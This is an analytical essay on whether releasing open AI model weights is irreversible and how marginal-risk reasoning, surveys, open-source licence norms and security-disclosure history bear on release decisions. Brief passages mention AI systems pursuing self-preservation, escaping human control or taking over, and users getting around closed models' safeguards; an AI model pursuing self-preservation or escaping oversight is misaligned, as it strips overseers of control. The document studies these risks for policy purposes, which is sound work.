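Researchers' judgments depend on how the work will be used. A researcher can turn down a weapons project and accept one on logistics, but a developer who publishes weights can't choose who downloads them or why. Two people who both object to autonomous weapons may therefore disagree about publication, with one wanting to withhold the model because weapons makers could use it and the other wanting to publish it and blame the weapons makers if they do. To persuade the second person, an advocate of withholding has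 to show why a developer should answer for a use that somebody else chose, which the permanence of the release does not establish.

### Questions about open models

In the 2024 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether "Advanced AI models should be open-source", and most respondents agreed. Since 77% also picked misinformation as a possible harm of AI, at least about a quarter of the sample must have held both opinions.

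The survey deliberately left "open-source" undefined, so some respondents may have pictured downloadable weights and others a fully documented model with its training data. The statement also doesn't mention any particular danger, so a person can accept it as a general policy and still oppose publishing a model that testers have found to be dangerous.

Respondents were willing to restrict the use of public material for other reasons. Only about a quarter thought AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images, while 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers chose requiring explicit permission from the original creator. Creators with a claim to protection are easy to identify, unlike the victims of future misuse, who are unknown.

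Researchers can also want AI development to slow down without wanting models withheld. Tech Brew reports that four in ten of the 2024 respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. In Field's smaller survey, 42% wanted people to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, "eventually, but not soon", and a further 7% wanted nobody ever to build it. Someone worried about corporate power could reasonably support slower development, which would restrain the leading companies, but oppose withholding weights, which restrains everyone except the company that has them.

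Believing that AGI is inevitable may also affect how researchers judge release decisions. Of the 2024 respondents, 51% thought AGI inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% against 1%), but also more likely to want fast development. In the worked example, waiting loses its value as a rival's release becomes certain. Researchers who believe a technology is coming anyway may reason the same way, and can fear it more than others do without being more willing to wait.

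*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites a poll on the website YouCongress as showing that AI experts are split on whether to ban future open-source models that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction. A sound survey with this result would be important because the question takes the danger for granted, so the experts would have to be disagreeing about something else, such as whether a ban could work.

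But the poll is weak evidence. Björkegren mentions it in one sentence of background to a study of bond yields, and gives no sample size, response rate or percentages. YouCongress now infers experts' positions from published quotations, and until September 2025 it also carried AI-generated opinions of public figures. People who have spoken publicly about a ban are not a representative sample of researchers, and someone has to decide whether a remark made in another context counts as a yes or a no.

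American voters appear to be less keen on openness than researchers. In September 2023, 47% of voters opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23% supported it, according to *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a policy group that commissioned the poll from YouGov. The poll differs from the 2024 survey in wording, date and population, so the two results don't measure the size of the gap. But they suggest that an advocate who has convinced the public should not expect the same success with a technical audience.

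### Familiarity with safety arguments

Researchers might reject arguments for caution because they have never properly encountered them. To test this idea, Field surveyed 111 people, about 10% of the 1,090 contacted. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS. Field also approached PhD students, a few professional contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

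In this small sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". At least a fifth must have agreed with both. More warnings about how terrible a catastrophe would be are unlikely to persuade these people, since they already take the subject seriously and object to exaggeration.

Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. It refers to the tendency of AI systems with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, but the detailed results show that more people had.)

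Respondents who knew the term were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, so worry may lead to familiarity rather than the reverse. And about a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, who know these terms and are far more concerned than the rest, so they alone could have produced much of the correlation.

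One of Field's statements, "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", is closely related to irreversibility. Overall, 35% agreed with it. Agreement was 15% among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans) and 41% among the others. The statement is plausible for a hosted model but not for a downloaded one. Field did not distinguish between the two, so the 35% may include people who were thinking only of hosted systems and know that published weights cannot be recalled.

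Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were not statistically significant.

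The survey is poor evidence that arguments don't work. Only 87 people reached its final third, about 22 for each text, and with groups that small only a large effect would have been visible. Participants did find Russell's excerpt the most convincing, which fits Gates's finding from earlier interviews that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by their own colleagues.

Zhang's, O'Donovan's and Field's teams did not test the irreversibility argument itself. Researchers could test it by giving all participants the same description of a model, its benefits and the evidence of its danger, and telling only half of them that nobody can recall published weights. If both halves gave the same advice about release, the reminder would add nothing to what a technical audience already knows. A further group could learn that a similar model was already public. Their answers would show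 how much of the resistance to the argument comes from doubt that withholding one model makes any difference.

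## Why does it matter so much whether others have released a similar model?

People who doubt that withholding one model makes a difference are usually thinking about marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to existing dangers. If a rival has published a comparable model, withholding a second one changes little. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a six-step test for open-weight models, and governments and companies soon adopted the same reasoning.

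### The six steps

An analyst applies the test to one kind of misuse at a time. One of the paper's examples is automated vulnerability detection, in which attackers use software to find security flaws in other software.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people likely to attempt it and their resources. Here they range from lone hackers to governments.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws. They also had a built-in advantage, because an attacker needs one flaw and a defender has to guard against all of them.
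3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools on their own software, protect it in several layers, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search with open models. They also doubted that closed models were much safer here, since a provider can't easily tell an attacker's search from a defender's.
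5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can use AI too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models don't tip the balance towards attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images altered without the subject's consent. People had long made these with Photoshop. Open models, however, let non-experts make them easily, could be trained to depict a particular person, and ran on a laptop or phone. So the test doesn't always favour release, even though several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

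They also applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including the report by Seger and colleagues. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it doesn't show that open models increase it.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't compare risks with benefits or account for the downsides of withholding a model. It also covers only known kinds of misuse, which is a serious limitation here because the irreversibility argument relies heavily on undiscovered dangers.

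### How marginal risk became the standard

Some of the same researchers had published a policy brief in December 2023 that recommended considering marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarised the brief for a conference of open-source developers and researchers. The US government's 2024 report on open weights also considered marginal risk. By January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness this way. The consensus was about the method, as most research at the time still didn't measure marginal risk.

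Industry adopted the idea too. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), company safety frameworks are especially useful for risks where a model is more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

Bengio and colleagues list both the irreversibility of open-weight releases and the marginal-risk approach among the key points of the 2026 edition of the safety report. They are more guarded about marginal risk than they were in the first edition, calling it "one approach" and warning that it is complex in practice. Later in 2026, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with what was already available.

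### Why permanence may not matter

Irreversibility determines how long the effects of a release last, and marginal risk is about how large they are. If a release adds nothing to what criminals can already do, that will remain true however long the weights circulate. Someone who reasons this way can accept that a release is permanent and still see no reason to withhold the model.

The permanence of earlier releases even strengthens this position. A hosted model is a weak reason to publish an equivalent because its developer might withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw published weights. OpenAI could therefore treat other open models as a lasting baseline when it tested gpt-oss-120b, which did about as well as DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 on a test of practical biological knowledge.

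An advocate of withholding is more likely to persuade this person by showing that the new model adds something. It may have an ability that other models lack, cost less to run or be easier to modify for harmful use. Two models with similar overall scores can differ in all of these ways.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Since the leading models are closed, people usually measure what open models add by how many months they trail the closed frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* makes the same comparison with the company's Intelligence Index.

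The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into an index and averages the lag over several months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, another research organisation, on the longest tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

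| Source | Date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Best open model on the Progress Index | 93 days |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Mid-2026 | Best open model on the Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Average since January on Epoch's index | 4 months |
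| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |

Most of these estimates are close to four months. The exception is the result for private tests, which may be more accurate because developers can tune a model to public questions or accidentally train on them. If so, the other estimates understate how far open models are behind the frontier.

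The lag also depends on when it is measured. The best open model in Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. Over a longer period the gap has varied more, from 2.2 to 9.8 months on the Intelligence Index. Epoch AI's previous average, from October 2025, was three months, so by that measure open models had recently fallen slightly further behind.

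All these comparisons include only models the public can use, and Raschka notes that companies may have achieved the same scores earlier in private. The comparisons also measure general ability, so a model that is four months behind the frontier overall could be level with it in virology, or a year behind.

One release in Raschka's figures illustrates marginal reasoning. On 1 December 2026 Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which became the leading American open model with a score of 323. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had been public for almost four weeks and scored 337. If Amazon had withheld Ergo, anyone wanting an open model of that general ability could have downloaded a better one. An argument for withholding Ergo would have needed evidence that it was better than Kimi at something dangerous, which an overall score can't provide.

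### Less time for defenders

A short gap between closed and open models weakens the case for one developer to wait, but it also leaves defenders little time to prepare. If open models gain a closed model's new ability four months later, defenders have about four months before anyone can use that ability without supervision.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM 5.3, one of the open models it tracks. Developers had published security fixes for the Firefox browser but not yet delivered them to users, and the model turned those fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Researchers ran the experiment, so it isn't evidence of actual misuse. But it casts doubt on the assumption in Kapoor and colleagues' sixth step that better models won't help attackers much more than defenders. An analyst who repeated their test today might well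 find a higher marginal risk.

If every open-weight developer waited another four months, defenders would have eight months instead of four. No single developer can give them that time, because the others would publish on schedule. A company that considers only the effect of its own delay will correctly conclude that waiting achieves little, and so will all its competitors.

### Small increases add up

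Suppose a regulator approves any release that adds no more than 5% to existing risk. Ten developers then publish models one after another, and each model adds 4%. All ten pass, because the regulator compares each with a world that already contains the earlier ones. Together they raise total risk by about 48% (1.04^10 ≈ 1.48), and 18 such releases would more than double it.

The increases also grow, from 4% of the original risk for the first model to 5.7% for the tenth, yet the regulator treats both the same. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* compares this to a boiling frog and recommends that companies or regulators first set a stable limit on the total risk they will tolerate.

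*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A developer can compare a model with the technology of, say, 2023, or with the most dangerous models available today, a baseline that rises with every release. With a fixed baseline, the regulator in the example would have stopped at the second model, because the first two together add 8.2%.

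A fixed baseline has problems too. It would block the second developer's release over a risk that another developer half created, and the first model would still be in circulation. It would also become outdated as defences improved. A moving baseline shows what a particular release changes, while a fixed one shows whether the total risk has become too high.

The example depends on the debatable assumptions that every model adds something new and that defences don't improve. Ten near-copies would probably add 4% once and very little after that. A 48% increase in a tiny risk is also still tiny, and nobody can measure the risk of a pandemic or a major cyberattack to within a few per cent, so a real regulator couldn't tell a 4% increase from a 6% one.

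### Who chooses the baseline

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI said they might lower their own safeguards if a rival had a similarly capable model with weaker ones. OpenAI said it would do so only if it announced the change and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

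A company that relaxes its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model has to judge whether the rival's model is as capable, whether its safeguards are weaker, and whether total risk would stay about the same. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do so reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it hadn't yet determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold, and it knows much less about other companies' models. Companies also have a reason to err toward relaxing safeguards, because safeguards take money and time.

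One careless release can therefore affect many models. If several companies measure themselves against the least cautious competitor, its decision gives all of them grounds to relax their own standards at once. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

*Marginal risk is BS*, an online essay, objects to the concept of marginal risk itself. It argues that companies should be cooperating to avoid unacceptable risks, and that judging each company by its marginal contribution makes those risks seem normal. It adds that because there are only three to ten leading developers, one developer's share of the risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total chance of a catastrophe were 20%, an equal share would be between 2% and about 7%, which few people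 would call negligible. But equal shares are a poor guide to marginal risk, because if one company withdrew and the others carried on as before, the total might hardly fall.

### How one release affects the next

In the earlier worked example, the probability of a rival's release was fixed, but a developer's own release may change it. Other developers can train the published model further or study it for techniques they didn't know. A full account of marginal risk would include the later models that a release makes possible or brings forward, but a comparison made on the day of release can't include them. Tse and colleagues recommend setting triggers for repeating the comparison as a model and its uses change.

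A similar model can also add risk by being slightly different. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that people can combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either allows alone. Some harms also grow with the number of users. For example, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice does more damage if another company copies it and attracts new users.

These effects are hard to measure, and some could reduce risk. Competition from free models might lower the largest AI companies' profits and so slow their investment. Open models also help people build defences. Someone who tells a developer that its release will speed up competitors therefore needs to identify what those competitors would learn from it. The argument is strongest when the release reveals a new training method and weakest when the model was built with well-known methods.

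### The first model with a new ability

The argument that a release adds little risk is weakest when no comparable model exists. The first publicly available model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would add all of that risk, and its developer could never take it back. Every later model would then be judged against it. Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity researchers sometimes reason similarly, holding that one more laboratory working with a familiar virus adds little risk but that work on a new pathogen may be unacceptable.

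Here marginal thinking and the irreversibility argument support the same policy. Tse and colleagues call for the most intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring when an open model is more capable than the best closed models. Hendrycks and colleagues, who want a ban on publishing models that could help build biological weapons, also object to companies committing in advance to release models openly whatever the risks.

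It can be hard to tell whether a model is the first to offer an ability. Open models usually trail closed ones, so a closed model probably already has the ability, behind safeguards. A developer can then say that the ability is already available, and a critic can reply that it is available only under supervision. The strength of that reply depends on how well the safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since users have found ways around their safeguards.

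### An estimate of the cost

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written soon after the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, gives numbers for such a threshold. It considers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It estimates that publishing the weights of these models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where only well-protected closed models had this ability.

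Most of the estimated 100,000 deaths a year come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. The essay estimates that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and suggests that open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the estimate of 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33%, or a substantial contribution from deadlier or more numerous attacks. The writer stresses that the estimate is very uncertain and depends on how many competent bioterrorists there are.

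At $1 million to $10 million per life, the yearly loss would be $100 billion to $1 trillion. The writer doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large, but still concludes that the benefits of publishing such models probably outweigh the harms, because open models could reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control. Safety researchers outside the big companies could freely retrain the models and study their inner workings, and the public would learn sooner what AI can do.

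That conclusion relies on a very large expected death toll. The writer puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Reducing that toll by one part in 16,000 would save as many lives as the open models take in a year. But an equally small increase would double the loss of life, and nobody can measure changes of that size. The writer also mentions that open models might speed up the development of more powerful AI.

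One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is right, developers could publish small models, keep the largest closed and still preserve most of the research benefit. The writer agreed that the benefit was uncertain, and also accepts in the essay that it would shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

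The writer calls publication at this threshold "a large tax in blood" and declines to campaign for it, but advises people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against it. Companies, in the writer's view, should at least remove virology data from training and press for better screening of DNA orders. The case against release is stronger for more capable models. The writer thinks publishing would probably do more harm than good once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. The case against release would also be much stronger if models significantly accelerated research on new biological weapons.

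The estimate of 100,000 deaths compares a world that has such open models with a world that has none, so it doesn't measure the effect of any single release. Suppose one company publishes the first such model and a rival would have published an equivalent four months later. The first release then adds four months of risk, or about 33,000 expected deaths. If both companies publish on the same day, each can truthfully say that withholding its own model would have saved almost nobody, even though the two releases together account for all the expected deaths.

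## How do open-source norms change what irreversibility means?

Open-source developers, who have worked with permanent releases for decades, readily accept the claim that withholding one model would save almost nobody. They made their licences permanent to protect users from owners who change their minds.

### Licences that nobody can take back

Copyright law generally stops people from copying or changing a program unless its author gives them a licence. The GNU Project, which began writing a free operating system in 1984, lists four freedoms that the licence has to grant. According to the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, users must be free to:

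- run the program as they wish, for any purpose (Freedom 0)
- study how it works and change it (Freedom 1)
- redistribute copies (Freedom 2)
- distribute their own modified versions (Freedom 3)

The Free Software Definition requires its four freedoms to be "permanent and irrevocable" for anyone who does nothing wrong. If the developer can cancel such a user's licence or add restrictions later, the program isn't free software.

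The open-source movement prefers business arguments to arguments about freedom, but its licences also allow any use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the movement's official definition, has extended this rule to AI. Its AI definition requires that people can use a system for any purpose without asking permission, as Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*. Meta's Llama 2 doesn't meet that definition, although anyone can find its weights.

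Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), require anyone who redistributes the program to pass on the same freedoms. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 don't, so a company can build a closed product from the code. The *Apache License 2.0*, as reproduced on Google's site for AI developers, describes its copyright licence as "perpetual" and "irrevocable". The MIT licence doesn't mention revocation, as Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, but developers have traditionally treated it as irrevocable too.

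Users can also fork a project, which means copying its code and developing it separately. The Open Source Initiative's *What I Learned from the Libertarians* calls the freedom to fork a crucial check in case a favourite supplier were to "suddenly become evil". The check works only if the supplier can't withdraw the code users already have.

Open-source norms lead people to read the same event in opposite ways. When Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost the model for almost three weeks. A safety researcher may take that as proof that a developer can stop a dangerous service, while an open-source developer may take it as a reason never to depend on a service that someone else can turn off. In 2024 Microsoft published the model WizardLM 2 under the Apache licence and promptly deleted it because staff had not tested it for toxic output. By then people had downloaded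 and reshared it. Microsoft couldn't retract the licence, as Gagnon and colleagues note, so from the users' side it had worked as promised.

### No duty to publish

Free-software principles are more compatible with withholding a model than this history suggests. The GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* holds that a developer who keeps a program private misses a chance to do good but wrongs nobody. The four freedoms set the terms of a release but don't require one. A strict believer could therefore refuse to publish a model that helps people make pathogens, but couldn't publish it under a license that forbids certain uses.

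In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, GNU Project founder Richard Stallman argues that software licences should not restrict what people use programs for. He says a licence that banned torture would fail because states enforce licences, and a state that tortures people would ignore this one. Developers also disagree about ethics. If each banned the uses they disliked, a system built from hundreds of components would carry hundreds of different bans, and most users would switch to proprietary software. Stallman adds that such bans would be wrong even if they worked, just as it would be wrong for a pen maker to control what people write.

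Other advocates openly accept the consequences. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* quotes the Open Source Initiative: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." When a campaigner for ethical licences questioned this idea on the Initiative's mailing list, Russell Nelson (2020) replied, in *Thoughts on the subject of ethical licenses*, that the First Amendment has no exception for evil people either.

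Stallman does leave developers one way to influence how people use their work, which is to choose what it can do and leave out features that lend themselves to something they oppose. A program that rejects certain inputs can still be free software under the GNU Project's definition, because users may remove the check. An AI developer could therefore leave dangerous virology out of the training data, or train a model to refuse some requests, without violating Freedom 0. But this advice suits ordinary programs better than language models, because the same knowledge of chemistry can help a student and a poisoner equally well.

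### Eleven interviews about deepfakes

In *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) studied how developers apply these principles when they know people misuse their work. They interviewed eleven members of a project that makes software for deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. The code descended from a face-swapping program that an anonymous user posted on Reddit. The project's leaders later rewrote it and chose the GPL as its license. The project's chat server and forum often had more than 500 people online at once.

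The leaders publicly opposed non-consensual pornography, which made up 96% of online deepfakes according to a 2019 study that Widder and colleagues cite. They banned people from the project's forums for even discussing pornographic material. But they didn't believe they could control what anyone did with the software. One leader, who had helped choose the licence, said "We've got very limited control" and explained that people are free to use free software.

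Contributors also thought it was too late to choose a stricter licence. "There is no takesies-backsies," one said. Legally this was nearly right, since changing the licence would have required either the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous, or rewriting everything from scratch. But members were using the licence's permanence as a reason not to consider other decisions, even though the leaders could still add safeguards to the official version or stop working on it.

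The leaders had discussed a filter to block pornographic content and a watermark to identify fakes. Many participants saw "no point" because anyone could remove them from the code. One leader expected a filter to make matters worse because users would move to a fork with no ethical rules or moderators. Another participant disagreed, saying that most people who wanted to make such videos knew little about the software, so technical restrictions would stop many of them. The project never tried a filter, so it is unknown which of them was right.

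Participants also argued that tools are neutral. One said you can't blame the people who make paint and canvas for an offensive picture, and others compared the software to Photoshop. Others thought the technology was inevitable, saying that people would use one of several rival programs if the project deleted everything, and that "this genie's out of the bottle". One leader thought someone had probably used the software to try to influence an election, but said that person would otherwise have found another app.

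These beliefs are hard to reconcile. Some participants were reassured that convincing deepfakes were hard to make, because the effort would deter people with bad intentions. By that reasoning, a filter that takes skill to remove should also deter some of them. The leaders were also working to make the software easier to use and its results more realistic, which would gradually remove that difficulty.

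Pressure from other companies changed the project's behaviour. GitHub, which hosted the code, put it behind a login page, and Google removed the project from its search results. In response, the project's leaders published statements on ethics and a code of conduct, and refused to help anyone making pornography. One of them also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussions. None of this recalled any copies, but it affected how easily newcomers could find the software and learn to use it.

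Eleven interviews can't show how common these views are. All the participants were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and the project's leaders helped write the invitation. Widder and colleagues chose the project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics. This makes the result more telling in one respect, since developers who care less about misuse are unlikely to look harder for ways to prevent it.

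### How the same premise comes to support release

Before anyone has published a comparable model, the fact that nobody can recall the copies is a reason for caution. After somebody has, the same fact becomes part of an argument that caution is futile:

1. Someone has already published this technology.
2. Nobody can recall the copies.
3. So anyone who wants it can get it.
4. So restricting our version would achieve nothing.

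The first two steps were true of the deepfake project. The third was only partly true, because the original program was of little use to people who couldn't get it to work. The fourth depends on how much the project added. Its members had rewritten the code and spent years helping users, presumably because they thought it made a difference. The project was a big improvement on the program posted on Reddit, but it may have added very little to what rival tools of similar quality offered. Participants usually compared it with those rivals.

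Most developers join a field after someone else has made the first release. By the time they hear the irreversibility argument, its main premise, that a release can't be undone, already supports the other side. For a deepfake developer, the fact that nobody can ever take the software back is already their reason for carrying on.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that researchers should disregard the prospect that another group will soon publish the same work, and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is good advice where a field can agree on rules, as a conference or a group of leading companies might. It is less persuasive to a volunteer whose rivals are anonymous and will publish anyway. Some of the deepfake developers also doubted that legislation would work, because they expected banned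 software to go underground.

### Licences with a way back

Gagnon and colleagues, most of them lawyers, call the belief that a model's release can't be undone "defeatist". They propose "modifiable" versions of common open-source licences, which would let a developer force users to move to a newer version of the model, forbid a particular use or revoke the licence entirely. The developer would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and give them time to comply. Anyone who had passed the model on would have to notify the recipients of the change.

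In one example, a developer publishes a model that analyses body movement to prevent accidents at work, then learns that others are using it to identify people for mass surveillance. Under an ordinary open-source licence, the developer could only object. Under a modifiable licence, the developer could ban that use and give everyone 30 days to stop.

A licence that the developer could revoke by notice would make a release revocable in law but not in practice. People who download a model anonymously could ignore the notice, though companies would probably obey it. Widder, writing for Stack Overflow, makes the same distinction about licences that forbid unethical uses, which corporate lawyers take seriously even if anonymous users don't. Widder suggests treating such licences as security specialists treat their defences, as a way to make some harm less likely. That is a sensible standard for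 preventing surveillance by a large company, but it offers little protection against terrorism, since one person who ignores the licence may be enough to carry out an attack.

A modifiable licence also restores the power that open-source licences were designed to remove. A developer could cite safety when its real motive was to hurt a competitor. Gagnon and colleagues propose a good-faith rule that forbids this, but a small company might have to go to court to prove that the developer broke it. They accept that some users would avoid such models for fear of having to replace them later. The models would also be nonfree under the GNU Project's definition.

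Still, support for unconditional openness is no longer universal, even among people who work on open AI. Smith and colleagues held a workshop with 75 registered participants, more than half from universities. One group's proposals included both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". Participants also proposed making it possible to withdraw models. The workshop collected ideas without seeking consensus, so it can't show how much support each proposal had.

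### What computer security taught developers

Many developers distrust secrecy because of the history of computer security. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures the whole system, so long as the key remains secret. Engineers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and they take it to mean that designers should not rely on hiding how a system works. Hidden designs leak, and few outsiders can check them for mistakes while they stay hidden.

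Kerckhoffs's principle concerns systems that protect something, and it still requires the key to stay secret, so it doesn't imply that publishing every secret makes people safer. If a model's knowledge would let someone build a weapon, its weights are more like the key than the cipher.

In the early 1990s, researchers who found a flaw in a program usually reported it privately to the company that made it. Many complained that companies then didn't fix the flaw, because customers didn't know about it. Some researchers began publishing full details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, founded in 1993, to force companies to act. Companies replied that this helped attackers, and in 2001 a Microsoft security manager called the practice "information anarchy". Most of the field eventually settled on a compromise: researchers warn the company first and publish after a deadline, often 90 days.

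Security researchers accept a delay in publishing software flaws when it is short, has an end date and gives someone time to write a fix. A proposal to withhold a model until society is ready usually has none of these features. One of two students who copied OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 objected on similar grounds, telling Shevlane and Dafoe that delays for software flaws often last about a month, while OpenAI was holding its model back for several.

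Developers also learned from the dispute over encryption to distrust official warnings. For most of the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, at first under the same rules as weapons. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP, released in 1991, soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and brought no charges. Supporters later printed the program's code in books, which the rules didn't cover, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages to rebuild it. In 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

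In 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh told the Senate that strong encryption would devastate the fight against crime and terrorism unless the authorities kept a way to read messages. Strong encryption spread without such access, and online shopping and banking came to depend on it. Until 2012, American courts' annual wiretap reports recorded no case in which encryption had defeated investigators. Freeh's warning was exaggerated but not baseless, since police did later struggle with locked phones and encrypted messages.

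The government's alternative also failed. In 1993 it promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls with a secret method and let the authorities obtain the keys. The following year the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass this access. To many developers this proved Kerckhoffs right, since an outsider found a fault that the designers had missed.

Developers learned that governments can't contain published code, that restrictions mostly burden people who obey them, and that officials exaggerate. An essay from the GNU Project argues that any attempt to block the sharing of information leads to the same harsh methods, whatever the motive. Someone who believes that won't find a restriction more acceptable because its purpose is safety.

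Export restrictions did keep strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years, and some of the damage outlasted them. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export, which let attackers break supposedly secure connections. Encryption is also mainly a defensive tool, so a failed warning about it is weak evidence about a model that could help attackers more than defenders.

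### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

Shevlane and Dafoe tested whether the lessons of computer security apply to AI. They found that both sides of the GPT-2 debate borrowed ideas from that field. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised the delay by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he said the dangers were a reason for openness, because researchers need access to the tools they are defending against.

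Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers because developers can fix it quickly and cheaply. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the same is true in other fields. The table draws on their examples.

| Weakness | Possible defence | Difficulty of spreading the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | A patch, often ready within weeks | Low: many programs update automatically |
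| Building locks with a master key | Locks without a master key | High: someone has to replace each lock |
| Trust in a familiar voice on the phone | Other proof of identity, or software that detects fakes | High: people have to change their habits or let software monitor calls |
| Vulnerability to a new virus | A vaccine or treatment, if scientists can develop one | High: people have to receive it |
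| Vulnerability to nuclear weapons | No adequate defence | Not applicable |

In 2003, Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. Locksmiths called this irresponsible. Blaze came from a field where publishing a flaw leads to a repair, but he acknowledged that the only simple and complete remedy here was to give up master keys.

AI systems can imitate people, so their misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive over the phone. Recognising people by voice is useful, and no software update can stop the public from doing it. Software might detect fake voices, but it would have to monitor calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train their systems to evade detection.

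Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They base this on an argument and a few examples, not measurements. Their conclusion isn't a case for secrecy, because they leave out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress.

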